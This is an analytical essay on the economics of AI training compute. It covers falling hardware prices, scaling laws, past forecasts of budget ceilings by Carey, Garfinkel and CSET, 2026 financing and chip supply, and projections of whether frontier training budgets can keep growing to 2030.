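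The final run of a research project comes after earlier experiments, and a group that waits 50 days for each result can't try many ideas. MIT FutureTech thinks this delayed the methods themselves. It quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the speed of computers kept neural networks "relatively small". It also points out that large collections of text and images exist because hundreds of millions of people could afford a computer and an internet connection. In that case, cheap computing gave AlexNet its training data as well as its chips. Both are good arguments that falling prices mattered, but they don't show that falling prices caused budgets to grow, because both would hold even if no laboratory had ever spent more.

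It also seems unlikely that high prices had kept early training budgets small. GPT-3's run in 2020 cost about $2 million, a tenth of the price of the supercomputer that Moravec said in 1998 nobody would use for AI. Large companies and governments had that kind of money throughout the 2000s, but they had no reason to spend it on one neural network.

### Other reasons to spend more

One reason came from the models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. The usual form is

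error = a × compute^(−b)

where a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. A developer can estimate a and b from small runs and then forecast the result of a run a thousand times as large before paying for it. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Sevilla called the scale of a model one of the best predictors of its performance, and training compute the best measure of scale that he and his colleagues had found.

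In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI, recalls that in about 2011 AI seemed to need better ideas, and he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. The GPT-3 paper persuaded him that simply training a larger model would improve its performance at many tasks. After that, he knew exactly what he would do with ten times the computing, and he would have asked for more.

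Karpathy would have turned down a free machine in 2011, so lower prices would not have led him to use more compute. His demand changed because of a result about neural networks. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the timing of budget growth much better than falling prices do.

Cheap computing still mattered for getting the result. At 2005 prices, GPT-3's run would have cost about $225 million. Runs a thousandth of the size, which might be enough to suggest a scaling law, would have cost $225,000 each. A rich laboratory could therefore have found the pattern in 2005, but it would have struggled to justify the cost of checking it at GPT-3's scale.

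Competition is another possible reason, and a standard model of contests gives a surprising answer about it. Two companies compete for a prize worth R, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the compute they use between them. A company that buys an amount C at price p, against a rival's D, can expect a profit of

R × C ÷ (C + D) − pC

It should keep buying until one more unit of computing adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs:

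R × D ÷ (C + D)² = p

If the companies are alike, C equals D, and the equation becomes

pC = R ÷ 4

The left side is each company's budget, which depends only on the prize. If computing becomes half as expensive, both companies train models twice as large, neither gains on the other, and budgets stay the same, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Adding rivals can raise total spending only from half the prize to nearly all of it, so budgets can keep growing year after year only if the prize grows.

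Real companies don't know how big the prize is or how likely they are to win it, so this doesn't prove how they behave. But it suggests that competition would have led to about the same budgets at 2000s hardware prices, with much smaller models. Those smaller models might have been useless, though, and then there would have been no prize.

Revenue from AI products depends more directly on hardware prices, because companies have to run their models as well as train them. SemiAnalysis says that it used billions of tokens in a single week of 2026, at around $5 per million, and that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. At 2005 hardware prices, the computing for those tokens would have cost about 740 times as much. If the price to users had risen in proportion, a million tokens would have cost $3,700, and a return of $25 to $50 would have covered about 1% of that. Even at 2012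 prices, with costs 80 times as high as today's, most of this business would have lost money. A few uses would be worth $3,700 per million tokens, but they probably wouldn't bring in enough to pay for a training run like Grok 4's.

Revenue came too late to explain the early growth in budgets. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and frontier budgets had by then been growing for a decade. The link between revenue and budgets is much clearer in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter, and lists AI companies' sales and newly raised capital among the sources of demand for chips.

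Before AI companies had much revenue, training had to be paid for by investors who expected revenue later. Moravec had seen too few such investors in 1998. By 2026, AI companies could sign contracts for four or five years of computing, and cloud companies could borrow against those contracts to build the machines. Investors could expect future revenue at any hardware price, but lenders want to see customers, and there would have been few at 2005 hardware prices.

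The feedback claim is still true in a limited form. Falling prices made large models possible and then cheap enough to sell. Without that, neither scaling laws nor investors could have sustained budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. But prices had been falling for decades before budgets grew in response, and that growth came when people learned what a larger run would do. The evidence isn't enough to calculate what percentage of the budget growth came from falling prices, but it makes it unlikely that they caused all of it. For the years up to GPT-3, I expect new knowledge mattered more.

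### Did more spending make computing improve faster?

Kurzweil's equations describe a different kind of feedback, in which the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the world's spending on computing. If spending doubles, price-performance that was growing 37% a year should start growing 88% a year.

In 2001 Kurzweil saw such an acceleration in the upward bend of his price data, but he now describes a constant growth rate. In an interview with Science Friday, he called the trend "a straight line on a logarithmic graph". In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he calls the growth smooth and steady for 85 years, through world wars and economic depressions. If the growth rate followed spending, a depression should have slowed it.

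The figures he has published since 2024 allow a more exact test. They give 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 48 billion in late 2023, with a 1.6 trillion-fold improvement since 1959 and an 11,200-fold improvement since 2005. Dividing these into periods that don't overlap gives:

| Period | Improvement | Doubling time, later figures | Doubling time, 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
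| 1939–1959 | 4,300-fold | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 1959–2005 | 140 million-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

Under the formula, progress is more than twice as fast in the last period as in the first. By Kurzweil's later figures, it sped up by about a quarter, all after 2005. Since the growth rate in the equations is proportional to spending, this would imply that the world spent only about a quarter more on computing after 2005 than in the 1940s and 1950s.

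Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that even Kurzweil's own figure for 2023 is two orders of magnitude below his forecast. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* nevertheless argues that the old trend has continued almost unbroken. It adds one recent graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and objects that studies finding a doubling time of two or three years are a poor guide to the future. But the formula rises 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, so a shortfall of two takes up about a tenth of the chart's height and is easy to miss by eye.

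Other measurements show even less acceleration. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a doubling time of 3.7 years in data up to early 2017, with no sign of a change. The later estimates of 37% and 49% a year correspond to doubling times of 2.2 and 1.7 years. Together these are only weak evidence of a recent acceleration, because the estimates aren't directly comparable and the 49% covers only three years.

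Even if the acceleration is real, it is far too small to fit the equations. Going from 37% to 49% a year raises the continuous growth rate by 27%, so under them spending should also have risen by 27%. But the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, or 47-fold in six years. AI is only part of the world's spending on computing, but that part pays for the chips in these price series.

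More money probably did change what chipmakers designed, as Nvidia's move to matrix units and lower-precision numbers suggests. Kurzweil has since proposed another loop in an essay for *The Economist*, which Bownds (2024) reposted with some scepticism in *How AI will transform physical world*. Kurzweil says price-performance keeps growing because engineers use today's AI chips to optimise the designs of the next ones. To show the pace, he says the best hardware of November 2023 performed 48 billion calculations per second per dollar and Nvidia's B200 exceeds 500 billion.

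A tenfold gain within a year would be extraordinary, and most of the apparent jump is probably due to a change in what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI's series for chips bought at the end of 2025 works out at about 90 billion operations per second per dollar with 16-bit numbers and 350 billion with 4-bit ones, so Kurzweil's 500 billion makes sense only for very short numbers. If his new figure were comparable with the old one, the doubling time since 2005 would fall to 1.1 years, close to the 2001 formula.

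Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that the common versions of Moore's law didn't fit the historical record, and that chips had developed under very unusual economic conditions. Kurzweil replied in 2003, defending exponential growth. If Tuomi was right, the price trend can change when economic conditions do, and AI has become a large part of the chip market.

### When demand raises the price

More spending can make computing more expensive in the short run, because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. The rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test of how buyers respond to prices.

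With an elasticity of 4.5, a 38% rise in price would have made buyers cut their purchases by more than three quarters and their spending by about two thirds. SemiAnalysis instead found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. It describes the demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)". SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in a dramatic market, but fully booked capacity is hard to reconcile with buyers being very sensitive to price.

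A few months is too short a period to show what buyers would do over ten years. Companies with customers to serve can't easily cut back at once, and their sales were growing quickly at the time. That sales growth could plausibly explain why spending and prices rose together, even without a fall in the price of computing.

Higher prices also led to further increases. Memory chips became several times as expensive within a year, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres because servers cost more, which left less computing to rent. Others hurried to buy hardware before it became even more expensive, which pushed prices up further.

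## How long can training budgets keep growing faster than prices fall?

Shortages like the one in 2026 ease once new factories and data centres open. Training budgets have a harder limit, because a company can spend only what it earns or what others will lend or give it. Run length is limited too. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier runs would last a year by about 2029 on the current trend, and longer runs are unlikely. Price-performance has no such limit and can keep compounding as long as engineers keep improving the hardware.

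At the measured growth of 2.4 times a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $33 billion in four years, because 2.4⁴ is about 33. For any other ceiling,

years left = log(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ log(yearly growth in cost)

The time until budgets reach a ceiling grows only with the logarithm of that ceiling, so a much higher ceiling adds little time. A ceiling ten times as high adds 2.6 years at this growth rate, or 1.8 years at the newer estimate of 3.5 times a year.

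These are amortised costs, which include only part of the hardware's price, but someone has to pay the full price up front. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much as its training run, and the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost 14 times as much as Grok 4's training run. At those ratios, a $33 billion run would need hardware costing $460 billion to $660 billion, though the buyer could use it for other work afterwards.

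If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, nearly all further growth in compute would have to come from cheaper hardware. With price-performance growing 1.37 to 1.49 times a year, compute would grow 1.4 to 1.5 times a year, down from about 4 times now. A fourfold increase, which now takes about a year, would take three or four years.

### Carey's deadline

People made this argument soon after OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. He assumed compute was growing tenfold a year while the price of a calculation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from $10 million, his rough estimate of the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including its experiments.

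| Who pays | Most they could spend on one project | Basis for the ceiling | Trend ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | Amazon's or Google's yearly research budget | 3.5–4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 5–6 years |
| The US government, with specialised chips that make computing another 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | The same | 8–10 years |

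(His formula contains a small slip. It treats 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the first two deadlines forward by three to six months.)

The 3.4-month doubling trend ended long before anyone reached these limits. Even Grok 4's training run in 2025 cost about a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Training compute doubled about every eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

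Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why it ended when it did. AlphaGo Zero's unusual size explains part of the slowing, and small early experiments that had room to grow may explain another part. Carey had called his dates upper bounds, so the early slowing doesn't contradict him.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years. Had the trend continued until GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have produced a training run about 550,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-4's run was only about 130 times the size.

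Carey also asked which milestones the trend would pass before it ended. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which might be enough to train a program with an adult's abilities if its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the published brain estimates, this comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would have reached by early 2022. Grok 4's training compute came close to that figure in July 2025. By Moravec's much lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, training runs had already passed the milestone when Carey wrote.

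### Was fast growth in compute good news for AI?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, interpreted the same trend more pessimistically. Observers had learned that the compute behind recent AI progress had grown much faster than they thought. Each increase in compute must therefore have achieved less than they had believed, and they had also overestimated how long the growth could last. Garfinkel concluded that, unless something major changed, progress would slow fairly soon, and people would be disappointed by how far AI had come by then.

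He compared AI with drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the pace of discovery has stayed about the same. People usually take such figures as a bad sign for a field, and he wanted a good reason to treat AI differently.

*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, accepted that the trend would end within about two and a half years but disputed the rest of Garfinkel's argument. It modelled capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute is larger than expected, then either the algorithms are worse than expected or capability is greater. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore follows only if observers can already measure capability accurately, which the reply described as doubtful.

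The reply also forecast a project of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. That is about 18 years of brain activity at Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which used about twice that much compute, in August 2022.

The cost forecast was less accurate. The reply forecast that a 10²⁵ FLOP project would cost about $700 million in late 2019, or $2 billion to $3 billion if the developer couldn't share the hardware with other projects. Three years later, GPT-4's run cost $40 million and used $800 million of hardware. Much of the difference comes from Carey's $10 million starting point, which was about 16 times Cottier and colleagues' estimate for AlphaGo Zero's final run.

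Another prediction in the reply was that companies would be reluctant to move money from other research to AI. One commenter objected that manufacturers would build more factories if a new use for processors attracted enough money, and this better describes what happened after 2022.

Garfinkel's logical point still holds, but the slowdown in progress he expected did not happen. Growth in training compute slowed from more than elevenfold a year to about four- or fivefold, but compute still grew more than a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025. People also found the results useful enough to pay for, which he had no strong reason to expect in 2019.

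### A training run that costs more than the US economy

In a January 2022 report for CSET, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made the most detailed forecast of a ceiling. They extended OpenAI's trend using the price Google then charged for the use of its chips, about $450 for a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They then compared the cost of the largest run with the costs of some famous public projects.

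| Project | Cost | When the trend would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy | GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing barely changed the last date. It moved to November 2026 if prices halved every four years, and to May 2027 if they halved every two years.

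Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. They used the dates to argue that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. The trend had indeed broken, since GPT-3 used about 3,600 of their machine-days, compared with the 20,000 that the trend predicted.

They wrongly expected future progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and hardware, and on tailoring models to particular uses, than on massive increases in compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* likewise reports that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing early in the decade. But Grok 4's training used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's.

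All three obstacles they listed proved less severe than they feared, at least at the lower growth rate. The first was cost. They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million. They called this hypothetical model GPT-4 and estimated that training it would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the later estimate for the real GPT-4.

The second was the supply of chips. If the trend had continued, by December 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They assumed a stock of chips at the end of 2022 that works out at about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s. By Epoch AI's count, chips sold worldwide reached roughly that total only three years later, so the assumed supply was too high, as they had suspected. But chip supply never stopped frontier runs, because they stayed far below the trend.

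The third was the difficulty of getting many chips to work on one model. The largest recent example they discussed used 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could use many more. By 2024, developers were training on about 100,000 H100s, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast.

Carey, the 2019 reply and CSET all recognized that their dates came from extending a very steep trend. The reply and CSET both wrongly expected companies to hold back on spending once the steep growth ended. Neither considered that slower exponential growth, at four- or fivefold a year, might continue for years before it became unaffordable.

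### Who pays in 2026

Company spending is now far above the limits that seemed natural in 2018. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, some of which goes on maintenance, power contracts and leases for future data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that industry-wide AI investment will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Carey's limit for the US government was 1% of GDP, but that was for a single project rather than a whole industry.

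The cloud companies can't raise capital spending much further out of income alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Spending in the first quarter was $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

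The developers' own finances have changed faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it takes to make up most of the market for frontier models. Their recent revenue, extrapolated to a full year, was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts the full price of sales through cloud companies rather than only its own share.

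| | Latest level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion a year | 3.5-fold in about eight months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | About $40 billion a year | 4× a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About $50 billion in 2026 | 3× a year |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | Nearly $700 billion in 2026 | About 1.7× a year |

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In December 2025, Anthropic still expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. By the end of July 2026, its annualized revenue was $65 billion, well above what it was spending on compute. OpenAI's was over $40 billion, still less than it planned to spend on compute that year.

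Borrowing can fill such a gap if lenders believe the revenue will come. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before revenue jumped. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, is repaid last, and carries 8.5% interest. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google partly covers the rent.

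Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom and its partners plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. At the prices in the Anthropic deals, that would take roughly $900 billion of debt.

This is good evidence that lenders will finance very large machines, but they did so partly because of the guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Both companies earn money when Anthropic gets more chips, so they have a reason to accept risks that an ordinary lender would avoid. If demand for AI fell, they would lose on both their sales and their guarantees. This structure worked for $50 billion, but it may cost more per dollar borrowed at twenty times the size.

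### The share of the world's chips

Chip supply is the other limit. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips in operation, and that the five largest developers probably used less than half. Recommender systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI used much of the rest.

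OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose. The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown at a similar pace to OpenAI's total, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.

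A developer's computing power can grow faster than the industry's only until the developer uses all of the industry's chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% after five years.

More recent figures suggest that the room for growth may run out sooner. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew at that rate too, the two companies' share would grow by 60% a year. Starting from 15–20% at the end of 2025, that share would reach 100%, or every AI chip in the world, between mid-2029 and early 2030.

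After that, frontier compute could grow fourfold a year only if chip production grew as fast. With price-performance improving by a factor of about 1.4 a year, investment would have to grow by a factor of 2.9 a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $24 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

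### Customers compete with training for chips

Developers also need chips for inference, or running finished models for users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. *AI scaling* later estimated that capacity for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so better use of the hardware must account for the rest.

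A chip can't train a model while it is serving customers. When demand exceeds supply, a training run therefore costs a developer both the rent on the chips and the sales it could have made with them. xAI's owner trains its own models, but it judged some of its hardware to be worth more to a rival and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

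But customers also provide the money for the next run. According to Axios, total spending is rising because usage is growing faster than costs are falling. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it occurs when elasticity is above 1. Higher spending supports larger training budgets as long as developers put part of the income back into training. If competition for customers forced them to use nearly all their chips for inference, total spending on AI could keep rising while frontier runs grew more slowly.

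### Forecasts to 2030

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training budgets will stop growing rapidly after 2028 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. It estimates that frontier training systems became about 160 times as powerful between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Between 2024 and 2026 their full cost grew about 2.35 times a year, reaching $22 billion to $28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the forecast, the first figure is just about plausible, but the second is not without that commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would increase only as fast as price-performance improves, 1.4 times a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

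Epoch AI also expects the present growth to end unless there is an economic transformation. Its case for continued scaling towards 2030 rests on chips that frontier developers don't yet use, lenders' willingness to finance large projects, and revenue that has so far kept up. OpenAI expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025.

The two views differ less before 2030 than their conclusions suggest. If one path keeps growing fourfold a year and the other slows to 1.4-fold a year at the end of 2028, the first is only about five times as high by mid-2030, but about 900 times as high by mid-2035.

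Revenue is the main point on which they turn. Spread over a five-year lease like Anthropic's, the $140 billion system of 2028 would cost $28 billion a year before interest. Anthropic already spends more than that on compute, so this part of the forecast now looks too cautious. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year. Its affordability depends on how fast revenue grows from August 2026:

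| Yearly growth in revenue | Combined revenue in August 2030 | Lease as a share of one company's half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | $530 billion | 58% |
| 2× | $1.7 trillion | 18% |
| 3× | $8.5 trillion | 4% |

One company could probably pay for such a machine if its revenue doubled every year, but not easily if it grew by half each year. Both rates are well below the recent one. However, according to You and Bye, the 2026 surge may have happened because coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness. ChatGPT did the same in 2022, and growth slowed afterward. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so they expect either a slowdown or an economy transformed by AI.

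On this evidence, budgets can probably keep growing faster than prices fall until about 2028. Continuing until 2030 would depend on revenue at least doubling each year, which few companies of this size have managed.

Compute would keep growing even if budgets stopped growing, because each year's investment would add to the chips already installed. Suppose the capacity added each year had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and investment then stayed flat while price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year and no chips were retired. The total stock would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and about 1.5-fold in the third and fourth.

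A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* also disputed its long-run rate of 1.4, expecting chip production to grow 1.3 times a year and chips to improve 1.2 times a year, for a combined 1.56. The commenter added that weaker demand would force chipmakers to accept smaller profits, making each calculation cheaper for the buyer. The author replied that avoidable profits made up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing all of them would save less than three of the 22 years and could happen only once.
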